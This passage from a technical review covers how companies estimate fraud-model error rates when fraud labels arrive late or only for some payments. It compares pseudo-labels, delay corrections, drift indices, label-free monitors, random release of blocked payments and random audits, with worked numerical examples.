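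The simplest remedy is to measure delays only on old cohorts, but this gives the reporting speed of several months ago. The other is to include unreported cases in the calculation, as Chapelle's method does. Safari and colleagues warn that the estimated delay can still be quite biased when most outcomes haven't arrived, and they add a correction for this bias.

### Signals that arrive before the label

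Some companies use later events to label transactions provisionally until the final outcome is known. Meta loses revenue when users fail to pay for services or when payments are reversed, and it often finds out weeks or months afterwards. *Mind the Gap* (Sarig, Guy and colleagues, 2025) uses signals that appear after a transaction to create provisional labels, called pseudo-labels. For example, a company might find, in older data where the outcomes are known, that customers whose next payment fails often leave the previous one unpaid as well. It could then treat a failed payment this week as a sign that last week's payment is also at risk.

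Pseudo-labels are noisy, but mature labels may describe behaviour that has since changed. Suppose nonpayment in one group of customers has risen from 1% to 3%. Mature labels still show 1%, and collecting more of them doesn't reduce this two-point error. An estimate from pseudo-labels that is right on average but typically off by one point would be better. If nonpayment had risen only to 1.5%, the mature labels would be off by half a point and would be the better choice.

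Sarig and colleagues found a favourable balance between the two errors in tests on several of Meta's systems. On live traffic, their method improved revenue by a statistically significant amount, even after they accounted for unpaid and reversed transactions. This is better evidence than high accuracy on the pseudo-labels would be, because a model can predict pseudo-labels well even if they are wrong.

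Microsoft used early chargeback data to correct an estimate based on older purchases. Li, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information*, studied online purchases that Microsoft's software, its human reviewers or the buyer's bank could reject. For each risk score, Microsoft wanted to predict the share of purchases that the bank would authorize and that would prove genuine. Because Microsoft needed 12 weeks to learn the true share, Li and colleagues predicted the current week's share from the latest four weeks with complete data and the chargeback rate so far for purchases made two weeks earlier.

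In historical data, the partial chargeback rate was almost as informative as the complete one. For purchases from two weeks earlier, the complete rate had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the current share of good purchases, compared with −0.64 for the partial rate. One reason may be that banks and reviewers reject more purchases when fraud reports increase, so early reports help predict their behavior.

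Li and colleagues recorded their predictions for 10 weeks and checked them 12 weeks later. The best of five learning methods had a typical error of about eight percentage points in predicting the share of authorized and genuine purchases. All five methods used the partial rate, so the comparison doesn't show how much that rate helped. Errors usually grew when the researchers used their predictions to forecast later weeks. In one case, a neural network's mean squared error rose from 0.0025 to 0.0277.

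Other researchers at Meta are more cautious about early measures. In *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts*, Wilkins-Reeves, Darmon and Sinha (2026) point out that an early measure can mislead even if it correlates strongly with the final outcome, because the relationship between them can change. They suggest comparing past early estimates with the final results, using the average difference to correct the next estimate, and widening its error range to account for any variation in the differences beyond what chance explains.

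A fraud team could use this to put a realistic range around its projection of 200 frauds. Suppose its past projections at day 30 were right on average, but their errors had a standard deviation of 30 frauds on top of the roughly 10 due to chance. The 95% range is then 200 ± 1.96 × √(10² + 30²), or about 138 to 262, instead of 180 to 220. The wider range just includes the number of frauds in the example of slow reporting. The method assumes that the next error will resemble past ones, and Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues accept that no such guarantee is possible if the relationship can change arbitrarily.

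### Frauds that surface slowly

The main objection to early labels is that quickly reported frauds may differ from slowly reported ones. Dhama (2026), writing from Mastercard, argues in *Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks* that the available labels over-represent easy cases from diligent banks. Delays vary with the bank, the type of payment and the region, and criminals who know where reports are slow can take advantage of this without knowing anything about the fraud model.

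In the example below, fast banks report 80% of their frauds by day 30 and slow banks report 22%. A gang then moves most of its activity to the slow banks.

| | Fast banks | Slow banks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds before the move | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Reports by day 30 | 120 | 11 | 131 |
| Frauds after the move | 100 | 160 | 260 |
| Reports by day 30 | 80 | 35 | 115 |

If the company divides the new total of 115 by the usual 65.5%, it estimates 176 frauds. Its estimate has fallen by 12% even though fraud has risen by 30%.

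To correct for delays, Dhama weights each label by the inverse of its chance of having arrived by now. Here, a report from a fast bank counts as 1.25 frauds and one from a slow bank as about 4.5, for an estimated total of 259 frauds. But the estimate is less precise, because five more or fewer reports from slow banks would shift it by about 23. Dhama proves that uneven delays make the correction less precise than uniform delays with the same average. Reporting speed is hard to estimate for banks with few payments, so Dhama pulls their estimates towards the average for all banks.

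This correction depends on conditions that a company can't fully check. Its records must include everything that affects both how likely fraud is and how soon the label arrives, and every kind of fraud must have some chance of being labeled early. Dhama gives the example of a bank that processes clear-cut frauds faster than ambiguous ones. Early labels from that bank would be unrepresentative even if the company knew the bank's average delay exactly.

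Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried a similar correction on investigators' feedback, where the selection is more extreme. They gave the least weight to the payments investigators were most likely to check, but the feedback model then found 26 fraudulent cards a day instead of 32. They explain that these payments are also the most likely to be frauds, so the weights reduce the influence of the examples that matter most for alerts.

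That explains the worse alerts, but the model's ranking of all payments also fell slightly, from 0.87 to 0.85, when the correction should have improved it. The researchers used a different kind of decision-tree model for this test, which may explain part of the drop. The same weighting did work when they replaced the feedback with randomly chosen payments of more than €500, which is one argument for random audits.

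The evidence in favour of early labels is mostly indirect. Investigators' feedback improved the alerts even though it is highly unrepresentative. Microsoft's partial chargeback rate was nearly as informative as the complete one, and Meta's pseudo-labels raised revenue. But these are overall results, which could improve even if a model became worse at detecting frauds that people report slowly.

A company can check whether early-labelled frauds resemble the rest by comparing frauds labelled in the first 30 days with those labelled later in its mature cohorts. If the two groups involve similar amounts, banks and countries, and the model gives them similar scores, then scaling up the early figures is reasonable until criminals change their methods. If the frauds labelled later have much lower scores, a day-30 error rate will make the model look better than it is.

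Unrepresentative labels are less of a problem for choosing whom to phone, because the model learns from suspicious payments and then judges suspicious payments, but they are a serious problem for counting the frauds that the model misses. If a new scheme gets low scores, investigators don't phone the victims, and the feedback doesn't include the scheme until customers complain. Investigators could find such frauds earlier by checking some low-scoring payments. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expect them to ignore requests to do so, because each check would take time away from a payment more likely to be fraudulent.

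## The case for estimating errors without labels

If investigators won't check low-scoring payments, a company can still try to estimate how often the model is wrong about them, because it has the details and score of every payment straight away. Supporters argue that this data often contains signs that a model is failing, and that a rough warning this week can prevent more fraud than an exact error rate in four months.

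The simplest methods only check whether the payments have changed. Others estimate the error rate from the model's own probabilities, or train a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. The company can turn any of these results into an error rate only by assuming that something else has stayed the same.

### Comparing recent payments with older ones

The usual check compares recent payments with those from an earlier period when the model worked well. An analyst sorts the payments into groups, such as billing countries or bands of the fraud score, and calculates each group's share in both periods. If group *i* had share *b*ᵢ in the earlier period and has share *a*ᵢ now, the population stability index (PSI) is

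PSI = Σ (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × ln(*a*ᵢ / *b*ᵢ)

The index is zero if no share has changed between the two periods, and it grows as the shares differ more. Solozobov describes it as the most common monitoring measure in financial services. Companies typically treat a value above 0.2 as a significant change, but this threshold has no theoretical basis and nobody knows its error rate.

At the web shop whose foreign payments rose from 10% to 20% of the total, the domestic share contributes (0.8 − 0.9) × ln(0.8 / 0.9) = 0.012 to the PSI and the foreign share contributes (0.2 − 0.1) × ln(0.2 / 0.1) = 0.069. The PSI is about 0.08, well below the limit, although the shop's fraud rate has risen by almost half. If the foreign share had tripled to 30%, the PSI would be 0.27 and the company would get an alarm.

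The gang with stolen domestic card numbers caused the same rise in fraud without changing the mix of countries, so this index would stay at zero. Its payments might stand out in another way, such as by going to an unusual type of shop, but fraud is so rare that an index of shop types would barely move either. The gang added about nine frauds per 10,000 payments. If all of them fell into a group that previously held one payment in 100,000, the PSI for shop type would be about 0.004. An analyst watching that group would see a ninetyfold increase, but would have to know which group to watch.

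A high PSI doesn't mean the model is doing worse. In December, many customers buy gifts and send them to new addresses, but the model may judge these payments as accurately as before. *Monitoring Model Deterioration with Explainable Uncertainty Estimation via Non-parametric Bootstrap* (2022) tested the PSI and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, on eight public datasets. Both easily detected changes in the inputs, but they were poor at identifying when the model's performance fell and gave too many false alarms.

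*A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples* (2022) likewise found no link between drift and accuracy in deployed forecasting models. However, their accuracy hardly changed during the study, so it couldn't show whether drift would have given warning of a real decline.

### Estimating accuracy from the model's own probabilities

If a model's scores are probabilities, they imply an error rate. Suppose a model flags three payments and gives them fraud probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The expected number of frauds is their sum, 2.3. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, so the expected precision is 2.3 / 3 = 0.77.

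*Performance Estimation in Binary Classification* (Kivimäki et al., 2025) derives a full probability distribution for such measures. In this example, there is a 43% chance that all three payments are frauds, a 44% chance that two are, a 12% chance that one is and a 1% chance that none is. With thousands of flagged payments, the range of likely precision narrows, but this range accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that the probabilities themselves are wrong.

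The same sum over the unflagged payments gives the expected number of missed frauds. If the model left 1,000 payments unflagged with an average fraud probability of 0.2%, it probably missed about two frauds, which means it caught an estimated 2.3 of 4.3, or 53%. If the true average was 0.4%, it probably missed about four and caught 37%. The estimate of missed fraud therefore depends on very small probabilities, which are hard to check.

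These sums work only if the model is calibrated, meaning that, for example, 80% of the payments it gives a fraud probability of 0.8 are frauds. Fraud models often aren't calibrated, because engineers give the rare frauds extra weight in training. If frauds and genuine payments get equal total weight, a payment of average risk gets a probability of about 50%. The company must then convert the scores into realistic probabilities, which requires mature labels.

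Correcting a model's confidence in the same way for all payments may not be enough. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) explain that when one class is much rarer, models tend to be overconfident about the common class and underconfident about the rare one. Adjusting both in the same way can widen the gap between them. Their tool, MOVAL, corrects each class separately. It reduced the error of the estimates by 43% on real-world image classification, but they did not test it on payments.

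Calibration also tends to get worse when the mix of cases changes (Kivimäki, 2025, *Confidence-based monitoring*). *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that adapts the calibration to the new mix. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in tests on artificial data with input drift, simply averaging the model's confidence often beat more complex methods, but the ranking depended heavily on the case.

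Reweighting old labelled cases is another way to allow for input drift. When the web shop's share of foreign payments doubles, each old foreign payment counts twice and each old domestic payment counts 0.89 times. The weighted fraud rate is 0.28%, which is correct, and the shop needs no new labels to calculate it. This works if foreign and domestic payments are each as risky as before, and if the old data contains every kind of payment the shop now receives.

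Concept drift breaks the first of these conditions. Suppose many criminals stop making payments like the three flagged ones, and genuine customers start making similar purchases. The true probabilities of fraud halve to 0.45, 0.4 and 0.3, so the expected precision falls to 1.15 / 3 = 0.38. The model still gives these payments 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, so the estimate stays at 0.77. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) applies the method to astronomy and warns that it captures only the effect of a changed mix. In the paper's preliminary experiments on other real-world data, the method's estimates were less accurate when there was concept drift.

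### A second model that looks for errors

A fraud model has to be fast, but a model that checks its output afterwards can be slower and more complex. Sethi, Gupta and colleagues at Mastercard (2025) used this freedom to build PRODEM, which they describe in *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels*. PRODEM checks the fraud model with a neural network that receives the same payment details. The network learns to reproduce the fraud model's score and to estimate the probability that the fraud model is wrong.

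If that probability is above a cut-off, PRODEM counts the decision as an error. An error on a flagged payment is a false alarm, and an error on an unflagged payment is a missed fraud. PRODEM warns the company if the estimated share of fraud value detected falls below 75% of its starting level. It also warns the company if the number of false alarms, or the number per fraud caught, rises above 125% of its starting level.

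The researchers tested PRODEM on two nine-month datasets from large card issuers. One had more than 3 million payments a month, with fraud in 0.42% of the approved ones. The other had about 5 million active accounts a month, 0.91% of them fraudulent. They trained the fraud model on the first two months and the second model on the third, then used the remaining six for testing. The table gives the test month in which each method first raised an alarm.

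| Method | Payments | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the inputs | 6 | 6 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence, another comparison of inputs | 6 | 5 |
| Fraud model's confidence in its answer | 6 | 5 |
| Entropy of the fraud model's probabilities | 5 | 5 |
| PRODEM | 4 | 4 |

PRODEM raised an alarm a month before the best alternative on both datasets, but each method has only one alarm date per dataset. Sethi and colleagues don't report how often PRODEM would raise an alarm about a model that was working well. The alarm dates also depend on the threshold they chose for each method. For example, with 3 million payments a month, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at their chosen significance level should detect a gap of little more than a tenth of a percentage point. The test surprisingly didn't raise an alarm until month 6, so they may have applied it to much smaller samples.

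How well PRODEM estimated the size of the decline is easier to judge:

| Change from test month 1 to month 6 | Actual | Estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Payments: share of fraud value detected | −55.6% | −34.1% |
| Accounts: share of fraud value detected | −32.4% | −51.3% |
| Payments: number of false alarms | +201% | +170% |
| Accounts: number of false alarms | +173% | +144% |

All four estimates have the right direction, and those for false alarms are fairly close. For detected fraud value, PRODEM's estimates rank the two models' declines in the wrong order. A manager using them to decide which model to repair first would have chosen the accounts model, although the payments model had declined much more.

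Another problem is that a company could not use the published formula for detected fraud value until the true labels arrived. The formula divides the estimated value of the frauds caught by the total value of fraud, and it calculates that total from the true labels. The researchers may have meant to use an estimated total, which would add PRODEM's estimates of the value of the frauds the model caught and the value of those it missed. If they used the equation as printed, their estimates of detected value relied on information that nobody would have had at the time. The false-alarm estimates don't have this problem.

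The test schedule was also generous, because the second model learned from the labels of month 3, and Sethi and colleagues say that labels take one to six months to arrive. If labels took 120 days, a company would not have those from month 3 until the end of the fourth test month, the month of PRODEM's alarm. If they took six months, the test would already be over. A company could train the second model on older payments instead, but that model would be several months more out of date than the one in the test.

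### When fraud changes but payments look the same

Solozobov tested label-free monitoring on IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of about 590,000 online payments over 182 days, 3.5% of them fraudulent. The monitor combined checks on the distribution of the scores, the distributions of 52 inputs and the model's uncertainty. Solozobov divided the data into 30-day windows, used the first as a reference and simulated drift in the other five.

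| Simulated change | Windows in which the monitor detected it |
|---|---|
| Random noise added to three inputs | 5 of 5 |
| Noise added to inputs and some labels reversed | 5 of 5 |
| Frauds relabelled as genuine, inputs unchanged | 0 of 5 |

The perfect results for input drift are less impressive than they look. Solozobov counted a change as detected if the monitor's overall score was at least 0.05 lower than in the same window without the simulated drift. A company can't make that comparison because it has no undisturbed copy of the current month. The noise was also large, with an input PSI between 12.9 and 15.1 against an alarm limit of 0.25.

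The monitor was certain to fail on concept drift because it calculates everything from the payments and the scores, and the scores depend only on the payments. Relabelling reduced the fraud rate from 3.6% in the first monitored window to 0.2% in the last, but the monitor's readings were identical to those without drift.

If the payments in two months look the same, any method that doesn't use labels gives the same result for both, no matter how many of the payments are frauds. Suppose a monitor raises a false alarm in 5% of normal months. If fraud doubles among payments that look the same as before, the monitor still raises an alarm in only 5% of months. Making it more sensitive increases the false alarm rate and the detection rate equally, so its alarms are never evidence of that kind of fraud.

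Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even with perfect knowledge of the old labelled cases and the new unlabelled ones, nobody can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new cases without an assumption about how the data has changed. That assumption must be strong enough to determine how likely each label is for each new case. For a similar reason, a company can't certify a model's current risk without assuming something about how the data has changed.

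A visible change in the inputs doesn't remove the problem, because it can have more than one explanation. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two bell curves, and the same thing can happen with payments. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 payments use express delivery and 8 of those are frauds, while the other 900 include 2 frauds. A simple model flags every express payment. Later, express payments rise to 120 per 1,000. Express delivery may have become more popular, with each type of delivery as risky as before. Or fraud may have become more common, while criminals and genuine customers each choose express delivery as often as before.

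| | Before | Express delivery is more popular | Fraud is more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Express payments per 1,000 | 100 | 120 | 120 |
| Frauds per 1,000 | 10 | 12 | 38 |
| Share of frauds flagged | 80% | 83% | 80% |
| Share of flagged payments that are frauds | 8% | 8% | 26% |

The company sees the same 120 express payments in both cases, but fraud has risen by about a fifth in one and almost quadrupled in the other. A method that estimates the increase correctly in one case will therefore be wrong in the other.

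Garg and colleagues still think estimation is worthwhile when its assumptions are reasonable. Their method uses old labelled data to set a confidence threshold, chosen so that the share of cases above it equals the model's accuracy on that data. The share of new cases above the threshold is then the estimate of the model's accuracy on the new data. On standard image and text datasets, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method relies on confidence and correctness staying related in roughly the same way, and the researchers accept that it must fail for some kinds of change.

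### Alarms only for harmful changes

Some recent methods are designed to ignore harmless changes and raise an alarm only when the model is making more errors. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) says such a test should aim to limit the probability of a false alarm and to detect real harm as quickly as possible.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues at J.P. Morgan, 2024) also uses a second model to predict errors, but this model has an easier task than the one in PRODEM because it only has to pick out the cases where large errors are most likely. Suppose that in old labelled data it picks out 50 of every 1,000 payments, and the fraud model is wrong about 40 of them. Later, it picks out 80 of every 1,000. If at most 10 of these are still false picks, the fraud model must now be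 wrong about at least 70. The company raises an alarm once the increase exceeds a margin for chance, and it can check as often as it likes without adding to the risk of a false alarm.

The guarantee against false alarms depends on false picks not becoming more common. In the researchers' experiments, this condition held only about half the time. When it failed, the increase was often less than one percentage point, which mattered little for their data but could matter a great deal for fraud. If 2 in every 1,000 payments are fraudulent, an increase of one percentage point adds 10 false picks per 1,000 payments, five times the number of frauds.

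Amoukou and colleagues tested their method on US census data, with models that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. They trained a model for each state on data from 2014 and applied it to the other states over five years. The method detected 48% of the harmful changes, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. They also compared it with Detectron, an earlier method that trains new models to disagree with the original one. On the largest samples of health survey data, Detectron detected 98% of the harmful changes, but 60% of its alarms were false. Amoukou and colleagues' method detected 74%, and 4% of its alarms were false.

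Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use a disagreement method that needs less computation. They sample many plausible versions of the model's final layer and record the largest disagreement between any version and the main model on normal data. They raise an alarm if the largest disagreement on new data is higher than 90% of the recorded values. With 50 cases from a new source, this detected the model's decline in 99% of tests on tissue images. On heart-disease records, the detection rate averaged 69% but varied widely between runs. On hospital records from 2018 onwards, where the model's accuracy barely changed, the method gave few false alarms.

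The guarantees for this method also depend on assumptions about the change and the true labels. In practice, the model's new errors have to fall on cases where plausible models make different predictions. This is reasonable to expect when a model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 is applied to older patients, as in another of the tests. It is less reasonable when criminals copy the habits of ordinary customers, because every version of the model may then classify their payments as genuine.

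Few real attacks will leave every input unchanged, so these methods may well catch some months before the disputes arrive. But fraudsters, unlike hospital patients, have a reason to make their data look normal. So an alarm is a good reason to check some recent payments, but the lack of one is weak evidence that fraud hasn't risen.

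## The case for checking a random sample now

When an alarm goes off, investigators can look into recent payments that went through. They have much less information about the payments the model blocked, because those never lead to a chargeback. A model that turns away good customers therefore leaves almost no evidence of its mistakes, and these mistakes may outnumber frauds. Stripe's guide *Payment fraud detection* gives the example of a system that wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate payments when 0.1% of all payments are fraudulent. That system blocks about ten legitimate payments for every fraudulent payment attempted.

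The proposed solution is to select some payments at random, with a known probability, and find out whether they were fraudulent. The company then doesn't have to assume that fraud has stayed the same or that early reports resemble late ones, because the sample differs from the other payments only by chance.

### Outcomes that depend on earlier decisions

In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju and colleagues study data in which earlier decisions determined which outcomes were observed. Their main example is bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases them. Judges also base their decisions on things that nobody records, so released defendants may differ from detained ones even when their files look the same.

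The researchers' method, called contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. It starts with the people a lenient judge released, whose outcomes are known. The researchers then treat those the algorithm rates riskiest as detained, until the detention rate matches a stricter judge's, and compare failures to appear among the remaining defendants with those among the defendants the stricter judge released. A company with one fraud model and one threshold can't do this, because it has no more lenient decision-maker to approve payments that its model blocks.

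Lenders have the same problem with the applicants they reject. Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, approved 1,967 applications at random, including ones it would normally have turned down. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that 66% of these borrowers fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those Monedo had accepted in the usual way. Testing a scoring model only on accepted borrowers makes it look better than it is. In the paper's simulation, such a test predicted that about 1% of the loans a model approved would go bad, when the true figure was 21%.

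Selective labels also harm retraining. Manapat, in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk about Stripe's fraud system, describes a model that engineers retrained after a year with the same features and the same amount of data. The new model performed much worse than the original. The original had been blocking fraud all year, so the new model had far fewer examples of fraud to learn from. Manapat says that fraudsters adapting, which people often blame, doesn't explain such a large drop.

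### Releasing blocked payments

Suppose a model would block 100,000 payments in a month. The company releases 1% of them at random, and 380 of those 1,000 turn out to be genuine. Each released payment represents 100, so about 38,000 of the payments were genuine, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 35,000 to 41,000.

The probability of release can vary from payment to payment. Payment *i*, with probability *π*ᵢ of release, gets a weight of 1/*π*ᵢ, and the estimated number of genuine payments is the sum of the weights of the released payments that turn out to be genuine. The estimate is right on average because a genuine payment with a 1% chance of release counts as 100 payments 1% of the time and as none otherwise, which averages to one.

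In Manapat's account of how Stripe developed its version, the simplest design releases 5% of all would-be blocks. In his made-up example, 100,000 of a million payments score above 50, the threshold for blocking. The company releases 5,000 of these, and 4,000 turn out to be frauds, which represent 80,000 frauds among all the would-be blocks. Another 10,000 frauds score below 50 and go through. The model therefore catches 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%. Engineers give each released payment a weight of 20 when they train the next model.

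It is better to release many payments that score just above the threshold and very few at the top, perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000. The company then loses less money to near-certain fraud and learns more about the doubtful payments. Suppose the company would otherwise block 100,000 payments, of which 60,000 score near the threshold. Suppose also that 34,200 of those 60,000 are genuine, but only 3,800 of the other 40,000 are. Releasing 1% of each group lets through about 620 frauds. Releasing 1.2% of the first group and 0.5% of the second lets through about 490, with nearly the same margin of error.

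The company can also use the weighted payments to test thresholds it has never used. Manapat gives an example with four payments whose outcomes are known. A genuine payment that scored 10 and a fraud that scored 45 each have a weight of 1. A genuine payment that scored between 50 and 62 has a weight of 4, and a fraud that scored 65 has a weight of 5.

| Block payments scoring above | Total weight blocked | Weight of frauds blocked | Share of blocks that are frauds | Share of all fraud blocked |
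|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 6 | 60% | 100% |
| 50 | 9 | 5 | 56% | 83% |
| 62 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 83% |

With millions of payments instead of four, engineers can compare any number of new models on the same data. They have to release whole checkout sessions, though, because the calculation assumes independent events and a thief may try a card ten times in a row. Very large weights also make the results unstable. When Stripe first plotted its error rates over a moving 90-day window, the rates jumped whenever a payment with a very large weight entered or left.

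Adyen, another payment company, describes a similar practice in *Control traffic*. It settles a very small random share of payments regardless of their risk score and keeps them out of manual review. Some payments are never eligible, including those of €2,000 or more, those refused several times in a row and those from high-risk countries. These exclusions limit losses, but also what a shop can learn. The €240 headphones could be part of the control traffic but a €3,000 laptop could not, so the shop would get no estimate of how often it wrongly blocks people buying laptops at that price. Weighting can't fix this because it needs every kind of payment to have some chance of a label, as Dhama's correction for delays does. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this condition is rarely realistic when past decisions determined the labels.

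### Paying for the evidence

If the 620 frauds in the 1% release cost €240 each, the company pays about €149,000 for one month's estimate. Zamir's *How to measure false positives in fraud systems that hide them*, an article for the fraud-prevention company Sardine, notes that small companies may have neither the money for such a release nor enough payments to get a useful estimate. *Virtual Control Group* (Tocker, 2022), a paper from Meta, says that product rules or regulation can also forbid it.

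Random release is also no faster than waiting for disputes. If labels arrive at Ant International's pace, banks and cardholders will have reported only 406 of the 620 released frauds by day 30. A company that counted the other 594 payments as genuine would conclude that 59,400 of its blocks were mistakes, instead of 38,000. It could scale up the early reports, but that again relies on a stable maturity curve. Stripe's example leaves a 60-day buffer before using any payment for training or testing.

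Some companies try to infer the outcomes of blocked payments instead. Tocker matches each blocked payment with approved payments that have similar risk scores from a model, and uses the known outcomes of those approved payments. In a test on public card data with known outcomes, the best version's estimates of the share of fraud were typically off by about four percentage points. But in a simulation where the model had the wrong form, the 95% ranges from most of the methods contained the true value only about 75% of the time.

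Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a fraud policy at eBay on 2.06 million approved payments and 3.91 million blocked ones (*Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*). For the blocked payments, they rewarded the policy for agreeing with a newer risk model's scores. At equal shares of fraud caught, its precision by dollar value averaged 3.4 percentage points higher than that of a policy trained only on approved payments. But the blocked payments had no labels, so the test couldn't show whether the new policy was right about them. The researchers warn against treating the inferred outcomes as true labels.

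Inference is even harder when an investigator blocks a payment because of something that isn't in the data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives only a range of possible results here, without the assumption that the recorded details explain the selection. Random release doesn't need this assumption, because the company knows exactly how it chose the payments. It is also the best way to test an inference method. Kozodoi and colleagues ran such a test with loans that Monedo had granted at random, and found that guessing the outcomes of rejected applications could improve the scoring model only modestly.

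A company that can't afford to release fraudulent payments can have investigators review a random sample of blocked payments. This causes no fraud losses, but Zamir warns that some cases will remain inconclusive.

### Random checks of approved payments

Staff phone the cardholders behind a random sample of approved payments, regardless of score, and can have an answer the same day. Unlike investigator feedback on flagged payments, these answers also cover frauds that the model scored low. Checking causes no extra fraud, because the payments would have gone through anyway.

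Most of the calls will be about genuine payments, though. Stripe's *How we built it* puts fraud at about one in 1,000 payments. At that rate, 1,000 random checks find one fraudulent payment on average, and 37% of such samples contain none.

If a fraction *p* of approved payments are frauds, the chance that *n* random checks find none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of *p* or more with 95% confidence, the company needs enough clean checks to bring this chance down to 5%:

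*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.1%, this is −2.9957 / −0.0010005 = 2,994.2, so the company needs 2,995 checks that find no fraud. The table shows how long these checks take for a team that can check 100 cards a day, like the one in Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' tests.

| Fraud rate to rule out | Checks needed, with no fraud found | Days if the team does nothing else | Days at five random checks a day |
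|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 3 | 60 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 30 | 599 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 300 | 5,992 |

At five checks a day, ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes longer than waiting for the disputes, and the model and the fraud may both have changed before the team finishes. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) weighs the need for fresh audits against this workload. Even if the true rate is 0.05%, half the limit, there is only a 22% chance that the required 2,995 checks find no fraud. If they find one fraud, the company needs about 4,740 checks in total to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

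Small random audits of approved payments are most useful for finding large errors quickly. For small errors, disputes will eventually provide better figures at no extra cost. Blocked payments never receive a later label, so even a modest sample of them provides information that waiting would not.

The company can save time by checking risky payments more often, as long as it records each payment's chance of being checked. Suppose 50,000 of a million approved payments scored just below the threshold, and staff check a random 500 of these and a random 500 of the other 950,000. If they find ten frauds in the first group, the company estimates that this group contains 1,000. If they find none in the second, that group could still contain up to about 5,700 at 95% confidence, so most of the uncertainty comes from the payments that look safest.

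In *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) recommend a similar compromise for insurance claims. Insurers usually investigate the claims with the highest predicted chance of fraud. In simulations, a model that learned only from these claims could settle on the wrong pattern, however many the insurer investigated. They suggest choosing claims at random in proportion to the prediction instead, so a claim with a 10% predicted chance of fraud is ten times as likely to be picked as one with 1%. A model that learned from claims chosen this way found the right pattern in the simulations, though the researchers have not proved that it always will.

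*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measures rare errors in AI language models by making them more common, labeling a batch of 1,024 outputs and reweighting the results to recover the original failure rate. This gave good estimates down to a few failures per 100,000 outputs, whereas labeling the same number of ordinary outputs usually found no failures. The estimates were poor when the amplified failures didn't include the kinds that occurred naturally. A bank would face the same problem if it staged fraud to measure the real rate.

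### When the check is wrong

All these calculations assume that staff recognize every fraud and never accuse a genuine customer. Tocker calls manual fraud labels extremely noisy, and when fraud is rare, false accusations can outnumber the real cases even if reviewers seldom make them. Suppose 0.1% of payments are frauds, and reviewers working from the payment records recognize 90% of them but also call 1% of genuine payments fraudulent. They will report a fraud rate of 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 99.9%, or about 1.09%, which is about eleven times the true rate.

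*Noisy but Valid* (2026) makes the corresponding correction for AI judges, which are models that assess another model's answers. People first label a small set of cases, and the researchers measure how often the judge reports a failure when there is one (the true positive rate, TPR) and when there isn't (the false positive rate, FPR). To test whether the real failure rate is below *α*, they compare the judge's reported rate with

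FPR + (TPR − FPR) × *α*

With the reviewers' figures and an *α* of 0.1%, this gives the same 1.09%. The estimated fraud rate is very sensitive to the false positive rate. If the false positive rate is really 0.9% instead of 1%, a reported rate of 1.09% implies that 0.21% of payments are frauds, about twice the 0.1% assumed above. Measuring the false positive rate precisely enough to detect this difference would take thousands of carefully labelled genuine payments.

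### Adding machine judgments

A company can get more out of a small random sample by combining it with a machine's judgment of every payment. This technique, prediction-powered inference, starts with the machine's error rate and corrects it using the cases that people have also checked:

estimate = machine's average on all cases + average of (human label − machine label) on the checked cases

Suppose a machine labels 0.25% of 100,000 approved payments as fraud. Staff check a random sample of 2,000 and find four frauds. The machine had labelled all four as fraud, along with one genuine payment in the sample. It therefore overcounted by 1 in 2,000, or 0.05 percentage points, and subtracting this from 0.25% gives an estimated fraud rate of 0.20%. The staff's checks alone give the same estimate, but adding the machine's labels roughly halves the margin of error, from about 0.2 percentage points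 to 0.1.

The correction removes the machine's bias on average, but the machine's labels still have to match the staff's often enough. If the machine had labelled seven genuine customers in the sample as frauds and missed one of the four real frauds, the combined estimate would be less precise than the staff's own. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the machine's labels by an adjustable factor. With the right factor, the estimate is at least as precise as one from human labels alone, because a factor of zero leaves the machine's labels out.

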